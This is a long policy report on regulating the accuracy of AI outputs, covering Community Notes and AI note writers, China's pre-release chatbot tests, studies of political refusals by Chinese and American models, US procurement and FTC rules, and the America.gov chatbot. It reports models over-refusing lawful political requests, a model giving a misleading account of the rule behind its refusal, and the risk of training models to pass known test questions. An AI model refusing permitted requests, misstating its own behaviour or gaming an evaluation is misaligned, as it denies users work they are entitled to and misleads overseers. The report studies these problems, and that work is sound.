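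In late 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries to leave out when expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. The Board did not judge whether the notes work in the United States. Because Meta gave it only summary figures, in confidence, the Board relied mostly on research about X in its reasoning.

The Board advised Meta not to introduce Community Notes in countries that are in crisis or prolonged conflict, have a history of large disinformation networks, or lack reliable internet access. In repressive countries, it said Meta should wait until it can show that it protects contributors' identities, including from police requests. The Board also recommended waiting where Meta cannot handle the languages, and being cautious before major elections if independent media are weak.

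The Board also warned about relying on a single scale of positions. The formula finds the division that best explains the ratings, which may not be the one that leads to violence. An expert told the Board that contributors in some country might divide mainly over a football star. Fans and critics of the player could then both approve a note hostile to an ethnic minority, and the algorithm would treat this as agreement between opponents. Even if the scale captured a real political division, it could miss others such as caste, religion or language. The Board asked Meta to test the system country by country and report on its criteria every six months.

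### Is agreement across camps a good test of truth?

The central objection to Community Notes is that people who disagree about politics can share a false belief. If both camps hold a popular misconception about nutrition, a note repeating it could score well, while an accurate note could fail because both camps think it is wrong. On a polarised subject, a true note can fail because one camp dislikes its implications. Contributors also rate notes for helpfulness, which is different from truth, so an accurate note on an obvious joke deserves a low rating.

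Defenders reply that a correction is useless if half its audience dismisses it, and that cross-party approval earns trust that experts often lack. In the 2022 survey, nearly 80% of Democrats and almost half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. At least 70% of each group rated them helpful or neutral, although most Republicans in the 2019 Pew survey had called fact-checkers one-sided. The surveys used different questions, so they do not prove that people trust notes more than fact-checkers. Chiara Drolsbach and colleagues made a more direct comparison and found that people trusted fact-checks more when they were notes explaining what was wrong with a post than when they were generic misinformation labels. Some of that gain may come from the explanation, which a professional could also write.

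Agreement across camps may also track accuracy. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which small groups balanced by party rated the accuracy of headlines, and their ratings predicted what most fact-checkers would conclude. But crowds also rely on professional fact-checkers, who are among the sources that displayed notes cite most, according to the Oversight Board. Cutting fact-checkers' funding would therefore probably make the notes worse.

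On this evidence, agreement across camps is a fairly good way to choose which corrections to publish, at least on subjects with good sources. But so many accurate notes fail to get that agreement that it is a poor general test of what is false. A regulator that treated a missing note as a sign that a post was true would clear many false posts.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X opened an interface that lets anyone run an AI note writer. The AI can only propose notes, and human contributors decide which ones X displays. X labels these notes as AI-generated for the people rating them. To start, a writer must pass automated checks on its 50 most recent notes. These check that links work, that the language isn't abusive, and that each note addresses the post's claim without giving opinions. After that, the writer's daily limit depends on its net success rate, with 10% allowing 50 notes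 and 20% allowing 500.

Li and Bakker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran their own AI note writer from November 2025 to January 2026. It used one model to search for evidence and another to write, both now well behind the best models. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. Centrist and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about ten percentage points higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about one point higher.

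X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes, 13% against 18%. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and get fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, 0.21 against 0.18.

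Raters found the AI notes better sourced and less argumentative than human ones. But they more often called the AI notes unnecessary (37% of unfavourable ratings, against 26% for human notes), often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. The share who called the note incorrect was about the same (24% for AI, 23% for humans). The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie in tone and sources, with no sign in the ratings that its notes were more accurate.

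Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. AI writers have helped raise the daily number of displayed notes by 86% since the interface opened, which has eased the shortage. The team judged its writer by ratings, speed and views, none of which measures accuracy. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studied AI drafts that contributors help revise, and likewise judged them by helpfulness and time to agreement.

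### Training a model on the ratings

X's note writer is also a direct attempt to train AI on this kind of agreement. One of its two writing models, CN Grok, is a version of the company's chatbot model given extra post-training on Community Notes data to make it write notes that people will find helpful. A second customised Grok model predicts whether contributors will approve a draft and rejects the weak ones. After a few ratings, another program deletes notes that look likely to fail. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that they do little to compare writing techniques, so it is unclear how much the extra training helped.

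A model trained this way learns what both camps will accept. If Friedl and colleagues' results on evaluators' errors carry over, it will also learn any mistakes the camps share. The training data could become less independent, because AI now writes most of the displayed notes that future models may learn from. Human contributors rely on AI too, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited Grok as a source.

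The same company, SpaceXAI, also runs the notes system, makes Grok and operates the largest note writer. It has published the writer's code and holds the writer to the same quotas as everyone else's. But X bars outside developers from using its interface or content to train foundation or frontier models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, so a competitor could not freely repeat the experiment.

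Human raters still check each AI-drafted note before the public sees it, but nobody would do the same for each answer from a chatbot trained on those ratings.

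## China: state tests that chatbots must pass before release

China checks chatbots before the public can use them, whereas Singapore's ministers act only after publication. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to assess them and register them with the government before launch. A technical standard specifies how many questions to ask a model and what share of its answers must be acceptable. This is the fullest case of a state deciding in advance what AI models may say. But the test mainly screens for forbidden content and hardly measures accuracy.

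### From "true and accurate" to more accurate

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, published draft rules on 11 April 2023 that required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. AGORA's database summary, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), lists accuracy among the draft's criteria for content. According to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, companies and lawyers publicly discussed and criticised the draft before the consultation closed on 10 May.

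The final rules, the Interim Measures, took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability. This change from the draft was sensible, since no developer could have met the requirement as first worded.

The political duties are firm, whereas the accuracy duty requires only that providers make an effort. As Pan and Xu explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Because a true statement can harm the nation's image, these firm duties can conflict with the weaker duty to be accurate.

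### What the test measures

In February 2024 TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, turned these duties into a test in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document was the basis for a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the same pass marks. The "T" means it is formally a recommendation, but regulators can use it when they register and test services.

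An answer passes if it contains none of 31 risks, which fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
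| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy | 20 |
| Failures in high-risk services | 2 | Gross inaccuracy, unhelpful answers | 20 |

Falsehood appears in this list twice. The first group includes "false and harmful information", which leaves out harmless errors. The last group includes gross inaccuracy, but only for services such as medical or financial information. An answer counts as grossly inaccurate if it departs far from "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception". Mainstream perception is a poor reference for truth, especially in China, where the government strongly influences what most people hear.

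For all services, the assessor checks whether the company's technical plans include measures to improve accuracy. The standard sets no minimum accuracy score for general chatbots.

The company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. People check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and software such as a keyword filter checks the answers to at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must pass each check.

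Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. The model should refuse the questions in the first, which cover the political and discrimination risks, and answer those in the second, which cover subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The assessor draws at least 300 questions from each bank. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

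Suppose a company tests a new chatbot and gets these results:

| Check | Result | Requirement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge 1,000 answers | 930 acceptable | At least 900 | Pass |
| Software judges 1,000 answers | 915 acceptable | At least 900 | Pass |
| 300 questions to refuse | 288 refused | At least 285 | Pass |
| 300 questions to answer | 24 refused | At most 15 | Fail |

The chatbot fails this part of the assessment because it has to meet every requirement. To pass, the company must get it to answer at least nine more of the last 300 questions, without answering more than three of the questions it refused in the row above.

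The limit on refusals prevents a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids Chinese politics altogether. The chatbot must discuss the political system while avoiding the 31 risks. TC260's version also told companies to screen what users typed to guide the model towards "positive" content. Together, these rules encourage companies to build chatbots that give approved answers rather than refuse to answer.

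With a single pass mark, a model can also pass despite failing every question on one subject. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern ethnic hatred, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that promoted ethnic hatred in all 25 answers, and made no other mistakes, would score 97.5%.

The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a source if a sample shows that more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", a label that covers 29 of the 31 risks. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the collected data, at least 96% must be acceptable. TC260's version also barred any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard drops that sentence but keeps the filtering requirements.

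### Who runs the test, and who can object

The company writes the questions and the criteria for judging the answers. Under TC260's rules, it could run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and it submitted the report when it registered. If it ran the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part had to sign the report.

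A company could write itself an easy test, but the CAC also audits models. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which found that specialist CAC teams focused strongly on politically sensitive questions in these audits. A company that breaks the Measures faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws, so it has to meet the published pass marks and anticipate what the auditors will accept.

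The CAC counted 238 services that completed registration in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which covers models they build. Universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part. Companies know what is technically feasible, but they have an interest in an easy test. On the political risks, capture by the state is a more serious problem than capture by companies, because the state defines the official values, audits the answers and punishes violations.

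Providers must accept complaints from the public and set a time limit for handling them. But each provider writes its own complaints procedure, and the standard names no outside body that users can appeal to. It also gives companies no way to appeal a failed assessment, and does not require anyone to publish the questions, the results or the reasons. Companies must update their keyword lists every week, so a new prohibition can reach a model quickly, but the standard has no comparable procedure for discovering that a prohibited statement is true.

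### The safety aims

The Measures' official purposes are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's rights, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Much of the standard serves these aims through rules that would be familiar to other governments. Companies need consent to train on personal information and must let users opt out of training on their conversations in no more than about four clicks. Companies must also look for backdoors in their models. Services for children must let guardians limit usage time. In its version, TC260 also told companies to watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or help make biological weapons.

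The same documents contain the political restrictions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the standards, notes in *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* that a companion draft counts physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule all as safety. Because a single pass mark covers everything, users of a registered chatbot cannot tell how much of its caution protects them rather than the government.

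### Refusals and errors in Chinese models

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, using versions from 2023 and 2025. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

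The evidence on factual errors is weaker. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, meaning they lacked the key facts, compared with 6–10% for the non-Chinese models in that part of the study. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, had rates of about 8%, within the non-Chinese models' range. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. That error could be a result of censorship or an ordinary hallucination by a model with little information about Liu.

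Newer Chinese models still treat criticism of China differently. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models assist influence campaigns, compared requests involving harmless claims with those involving claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the harmless requests but only 18% of the critical ones. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied with 70% of the harmless requests and 83% of the critical ones. DeepSeek was filtering by political sensitivity, whether or not the claims were false, though a developer could present its low figure as resistance to propaganda.

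*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models refused to help people organise far more often than they refused to express a political position, even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. They also refused some requests to write criticism that called for no action. In a separate test in Chinese, three of the models correctly classified such criticism as not calling for action 95.2% of the time, so mistaking criticism for a call to action probably does not explain the refusals.

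### American models and restrictive governments

Models built outside China also refuse to criticise some governments. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published by Meta's Oversight Board in July 2026, reports tests done that March on ten models from six companies, five of them American. Researchers made seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places, writing in English from an Australian internet address, and collected 13,524 responses. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

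For two of the seven, a critical protest flyer and a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Developer | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
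| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Newer versions have since replaced most of these models. The Board did not find the same gap for other requests. For both groups, the models refused to give political opinions 41% of the time and refused more than 90% of requests involving violence.

The models' explanations were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would not write a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but it wrote one against Donald Trump every time. A user who saw only the refusal would have thought the rule applied to all political leaders.

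Speech laws alone do not explain the results. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about it, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Perhaps the model treated anything involving Taiwan as sensitive. With only five places in each group, one unusual case can noticeably shift its group's average.

### Deliberate training or censored sources

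A chatbot may avoid a subject because its developer made it do so, or because censorship shaped the text it learned from. The clearest evidence of a deliberate restriction is a filter outside the model. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests in *InfoOps Bench* before the model could answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) likewise treats error messages and prewritten replies as signs of a filter. A refusal that the model composes itself is harder to interpret, because sometimes the model does not know the person it was asked about.

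The CAC has also reported such changes itself. In an account of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, quoted by Pan and Xu, it said that companies including 360 had improved their models' blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content.

Pan and Xu tried to separate the two causes by comparing languages. If censored Chinese text were the main cause, each model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. ChatGLM, which predates the Measures, refused least of the Chinese models, although its academic origins might explain that. Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that regulation caused the refusals, but deliberate restriction seems to best explain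 most of the gap.

Censored sources also affect models that no Chinese regulator supervises. Besides the training experiment described earlier, Waight and colleagues compared answers about 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. Where the press was less free, American models tended to favour the government more in the local language than in English. Removing state websites from the training data would not solve this, because only 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated text in the Chinese-language collection they searched came from known government or news sites.

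It is less clear why the American models refused requests in the Oversight Board's study, and the Board says it cannot determine the cause. The Board asked its questions in English, and the effect that Waight and colleagues found is weaker in that language. Caution about users' safety may have contributed. When models advised against protesting in the restrictive places, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive places. That advice may suit someone in Bangkok, but the requests came from Australia. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 Fast treated the two groups of places almost equally, which suggests that developers can avoid the disparity.

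If a filter or a model's post-training causes censored answers, the developer can remove the filter or change the post-training. But if censors deleted reports of a protest before anyone collected them, the developer has to find another record of what happened.

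## United States: "truth-seeking" as a condition of government purchase

The US government has set a truthfulness standard for the AI models it buys, whereas China's government decides which chatbots the public may use. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only large language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A company that rejects these terms can still sell the same model to other customers.

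An agency applies a purchasing standard through ordinary contracting. It states its requirements in the request for bids, vendors submit documents showing how their models meet them, and the winner's contract makes the requirements binding. If the agency later decides the model falls short, it can demand a fix, withhold payment or end the contract.

### The two principles

Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. Its first principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. They must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

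The second principle requires models to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order told the budget office to let vendors meet the requirement to be open about such judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A vendor can therefore keep some slant in its model if it discloses that slant, but disclosure does not excuse false answers.

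DEI is the only ideology the order names. Under the order, DEI in AI includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often different groups appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

The order gives three examples from unnamed models. One changed the race or sex of the Pope, Vikings or America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made images celebrating those of other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Only the first is clearly a factual error. The second is unequal treatment, and the third is a moral judgement that can't be settled by consulting a reference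 work.

### What vendors must disclose

On 11 December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget turned the order into instructions for agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires an agency to request four things from anyone selling it a language model: an acceptable use policy; a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

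An agency that wants more assurance can ask for the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and the training steps that affect accuracy. It can also ask whether the vendor modified the model to comply with another government's rules, which could reveal changes made to pass China's tests. Where practicable, agencies should not demand model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

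The guidance omits the words "such as DEI" from the second principle. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too. It expires after two years unless the budget office's director decides otherwise.

Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too weakly. The vendor tests suggested in the guidance include "prompt pairs", two versions of a request that differ only in their political side. A model that writes a speech for gun control but refuses to write one against it shows a slant. This tests neutrality rather than truth, because a model could pass by arguing equally well that the 2020 election was fair and that it was stolen.

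### The contract clauses

A clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) has applied to the department's new AI contracts since May 2026, except those for managing and operating its facilities. It requires vendors to warrant that they used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, but not that every answer will be true. Vendors must also fix repeated or systemic errors at their own expense.

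The department's version of neutrality is more even-handed than the order's because it names no ideology. But it forbids default answers that "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", which, read literally, conflicts with the duty to be accurate. If an employee asks whether vaccines cause autism, a correct answer disadvantages the viewpoint that they do, and the clause doesn't specify which duty prevails.

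The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, took three attempts to write a standard clause. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), in March. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes the stricter June draft. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version took effect on 19 October, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports its main terms.

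| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure the model follows the principles | Ensure the model follows the principles | Make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Ideology | Bans manipulation in favour of dogmas, naming DEI | Bans manipulation in favour of dogmas, without naming DEI | Drops the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements |
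| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's share of the cost of removing the model after termination | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, up to a cap set for each contract | Up to 25% of the affected order |

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the final text with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026). The principles still apply in part, because vendors must supply related documents and testing methods on request, and the order remains in force. GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its usual regulations, so a formal rulemaking will follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

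The Pentagon has left more to its individual buyers. Under a memo of 20 October 2026, the principles are mandatory, and buyers get three templates: a form for choosing which disclosures to require, and wording for requests for bids and for contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. Earlier that year Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, had ordered officials to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for buying AI. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes that order and raises the question of what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

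### Who judges a breach, and whether a vendor can contest it

Under the Energy Department's clause, the buyer is the first to judge whether a vendor has complied. If the government "reasonably determines" that a vendor has materially failed to comply, it can send a written notice and set a deadline for fixing the problem. If the vendor misses the deadline, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, switch off particular functions, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluations or move to terminate the contract. A bad evaluation may hurt the vendor more than a withheld payment, since other agencies may consult it when choosing a supplier.

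The clause creates no special appeal, but under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978 a vendor can challenge a contracting officer's final decision before a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. Judges could examine whether the department's determination was reasonable. However, a vendor that hopes for more federal work has a strong reason to settle instead. A suspension under GSA's clause would probably be harder to challenge, because that clause lets the government suspend a model at any time.

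To contest a finding of bias, a vendor also needs to know how the government reached it. GSA's clause lets the government run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The March draft did not require the government to share its questions or methods. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft would have required the government to share them only if it cited bias as grounds for action against the vendor. The government would also have had to give the vendor written notice and a chance to fix the fault before terminating the contract for cause.

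Some secrecy makes sense, since a vendor that knows the questions can train its model to answer them correctly without otherwise improving it. But the order, the budget office's guidance and the Energy Department's clause name no reference for settling disputed facts, so in practice the government's answer key becomes the standard. If the key is secret, a mistake in it could go unnoticed until a vendor loses money over it.

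Purchasing terms are better at catching errors in a model's ordinary use. The Energy Department's clause requires vendors to let the department log and audit conversations, so officials can re-examine answers that only one user would otherwise have seen. GSA's clause gives vendors seven days to report a change that materially increases a model's bias or reduces its truthfulness.

### The arguments for and against

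The case for the order starts with the government's right, like any buyer's, to specify what it wants. An official who asks a chatbot to summarise research relies on the answer and usually cannot see what shaped it. If the developer has trained the model to favour a political position without disclosing it, the government has bought a faulty product. The pictures of historical figures were a failure of this kind. Requiring developers to disclose system prompts and test results would help buyers of any political outlook.

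The main objection is that the order defines neutrality by what one side dislikes. It names no dogma of the right. Some of the concepts it lists also involve factual questions. For example, researchers study whether employers treat identical job applications differently depending on the applicant's apparent race. A model that accurately reports evidence of such discrimination satisfies the first principle, but an official could treat the same answer as "incorporation" of systemic racism. The later texts dropped DEI, which reduced this problem but did not solve it, because "unsolicited ideological content" has no agreed meaning. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase could be code for excluding whatever the government decides is ideological.

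Purchasing terms could also change the models that everyone uses. A vendor might comply by giving federal users a separate system prompt and leave the public version unchanged. But GSA's clause covers how vendors "design, train, and configure" a model, and training one model that satisfies the government is cheaper than maintaining two. If vendors do not know what the government will test, they may make their models cautious about any subject that could cause trouble, as Chinese companies have reason to do. It is unclear whether any vendor has changed its public model because of these terms.

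Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who also criticized the earlier drafts, thinks the final clause leaves "a little bit of room" for officials to coerce a vendor, but much less than before.

### Why purchasing rules may be lawful

The First Amendment limits the government's power over private speech, but the government has much more freedom to choose the tools it pays for. The order relies on this distinction, stating that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" but has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A vendor can avoid the order's terms by not selling to the government. No company can opt out of consumer law, which the Federal Trade Commission is using for its proposal on AI accuracy.

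This partly explains why critics of wider regulation find it harder to object to purchasing rules in principle. McSherry, whose organisation also opposes the commission's proposal, told Will that "we very much do want to evaluate them for bias" and objected mainly to the vague wording, without conceding that every term is lawful.

The government's power to set conditions on what it buys is limited. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled their speech outside the funded programme. By the same reasoning, a contract term covering the answers a model gives federal employees would be easier to defend than one dictating how the vendor's public chatbot discusses race.

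### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026 Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions from official government sources. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that the government built the chatbot with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The chatbot's answers soon contradicted Trump's own claims.

*Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports answers that the site's chatbot gave to Associated Press journalists. The chatbot said official sources did not show that widespread fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 election, which Trump claims to have won. It said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, and that Trump had already been elected twice. It attributed recent warming largely to human greenhouse gas emissions, although Trump has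 called climate change a "hoax". It also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, a name Trump has tried to replace with "Department of War".

Legum asked the chatbot about some of Trump's recent claims. It answered his claim that grocery prices had come "way down" by citing official data showing that they had not fallen sharply since January 2025. It answered the claim that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Joe Biden with a figure of 139 farm bankruptcies in 2023. It also rejected Trump's claims that Americans pay the world's lowest prices for prescription drugs and that the United States requires 72 childhood injections.

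The answers began to change while Trump was still speaking at the launch. When the Associated Press asked about the 2020 election again, the chatbot replied that it could not answer "political questions". It gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies, both matters of public record. Legum found that it refused the grocery question that afternoon but answered such questions again by evening.

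The next day, the chatbot responded to a question about fraud in the 2020 election with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). It still rejected Trump's claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden.

The White House responded on launch day that the chatbot would be "updated", according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). Its statement promised "the most accurate and reliable federal information" but did not explain the refusals. On 1 October it was still unclear whether the administration had changed the settings to protect the president.

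The timing and the repeated phrase "political questions" suggest that someone added a restriction. The model had the information, since it had answered the election question earlier that day. A rule against political topics that was written hastily and then narrowed would fit the sequence. An automatic safeguard triggered by a flood of questions about the president might fit too. Chatbots can also answer the same question differently from one conversation to the next. If the aim was to stop the chatbot from contradicting Trump, it only partly succeeded, as the answer on inflation shows.

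The first day's answers are some evidence that the purchasing rules had not made Gemini or Grok repeat the president's claims, but they are weak evidence about the models themselves because the chatbot drew on federal documents. An administration that rewrote its climate pages could alter the chatbot's answer about warming without changing either model.

The contract terms might not have prevented the refusals either. They bind vendors, so if government staff added the restriction, no vendor broke its contract. The budget office expects agencies that develop their own models to document how they apply the principles, but lets them judge the results themselves. The order also creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a citizen who could not get an answer about the 2020 election could not sue under it.

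## United States: the consumer-protection agency's proposal on AI accuracy

Consumer law also applies to AI companies that never sell to the government. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it against most kinds of business. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed that a company would probably be violating the ban on deception if it deliberately steered its AI model away from the accurate answers users expect without telling them, even if a state law required the change.

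### Where the proposal came from

President Trump asked for the proposal in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, which aims to replace differing state laws on AI with a single national policy. The order directs the FTC to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026). This instruction presupposes that federal law overrides some of these state laws, although the FTC had not yet studied the question.

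The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). An agency uses a policy statement to tell companies how it reads the law and which cases it may bring, but the statement creates no new duties. BCLP (2026), a law firm, found it curious that the FTC asked for public comments on a policy statement. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, had urged the FTC in March to ask for them.

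The five-seat commission approved the request for comments by a vote of 2–0. Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked for comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", according to the FTC, and said the replies would help advance Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. The comment period closed on 31 July, and no final version of the proposal seems to have appeared since.

### The argument in steps

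The FTC first argues that AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems "aim to produce the best output possible" within technical and resource limits. It cites marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as evidence. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, quotes some of the slogans, including "Like an expert in your pocket" and "truth-seeking AI companion".

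The FTC also argues that consumers rely on AI models' answers. According to the law firm Steptoe, the agency cites an AI developer's finding that people accept outputs without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time.

A company can then change how its model answers without telling its users. The FTC gives the example of a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". A company might also change its model's answers because of public pressure or a state law. The FTC concludes that in each case users get something other than what the company led them to expect, and that the company's motive makes no difference.

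The FTC does not count hallucinations and other errors caused by technical limits as deception in themselves. It also exempts restrictions that a company imposes for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect.

The proposal is mainly about whether developers are open about what they built a model to do. Because it excludes technical errors, it falls short of a full truthfulness standard. A developer whose model is often wrong could comply if it did not overstate the model's accuracy. It could also fail to comply because of a few deliberate distortions in a mostly accurate model.

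### The test applied to one answer

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. The FTC does not have to find that anyone was actually misled.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot what share of a country's engineers are women. The official figure is 16%, but the chatbot answers 30% because its developer trained it to move such figures closer to equality. The developer advertises "accurate answers to factual questions" and does not mention the adjustment.

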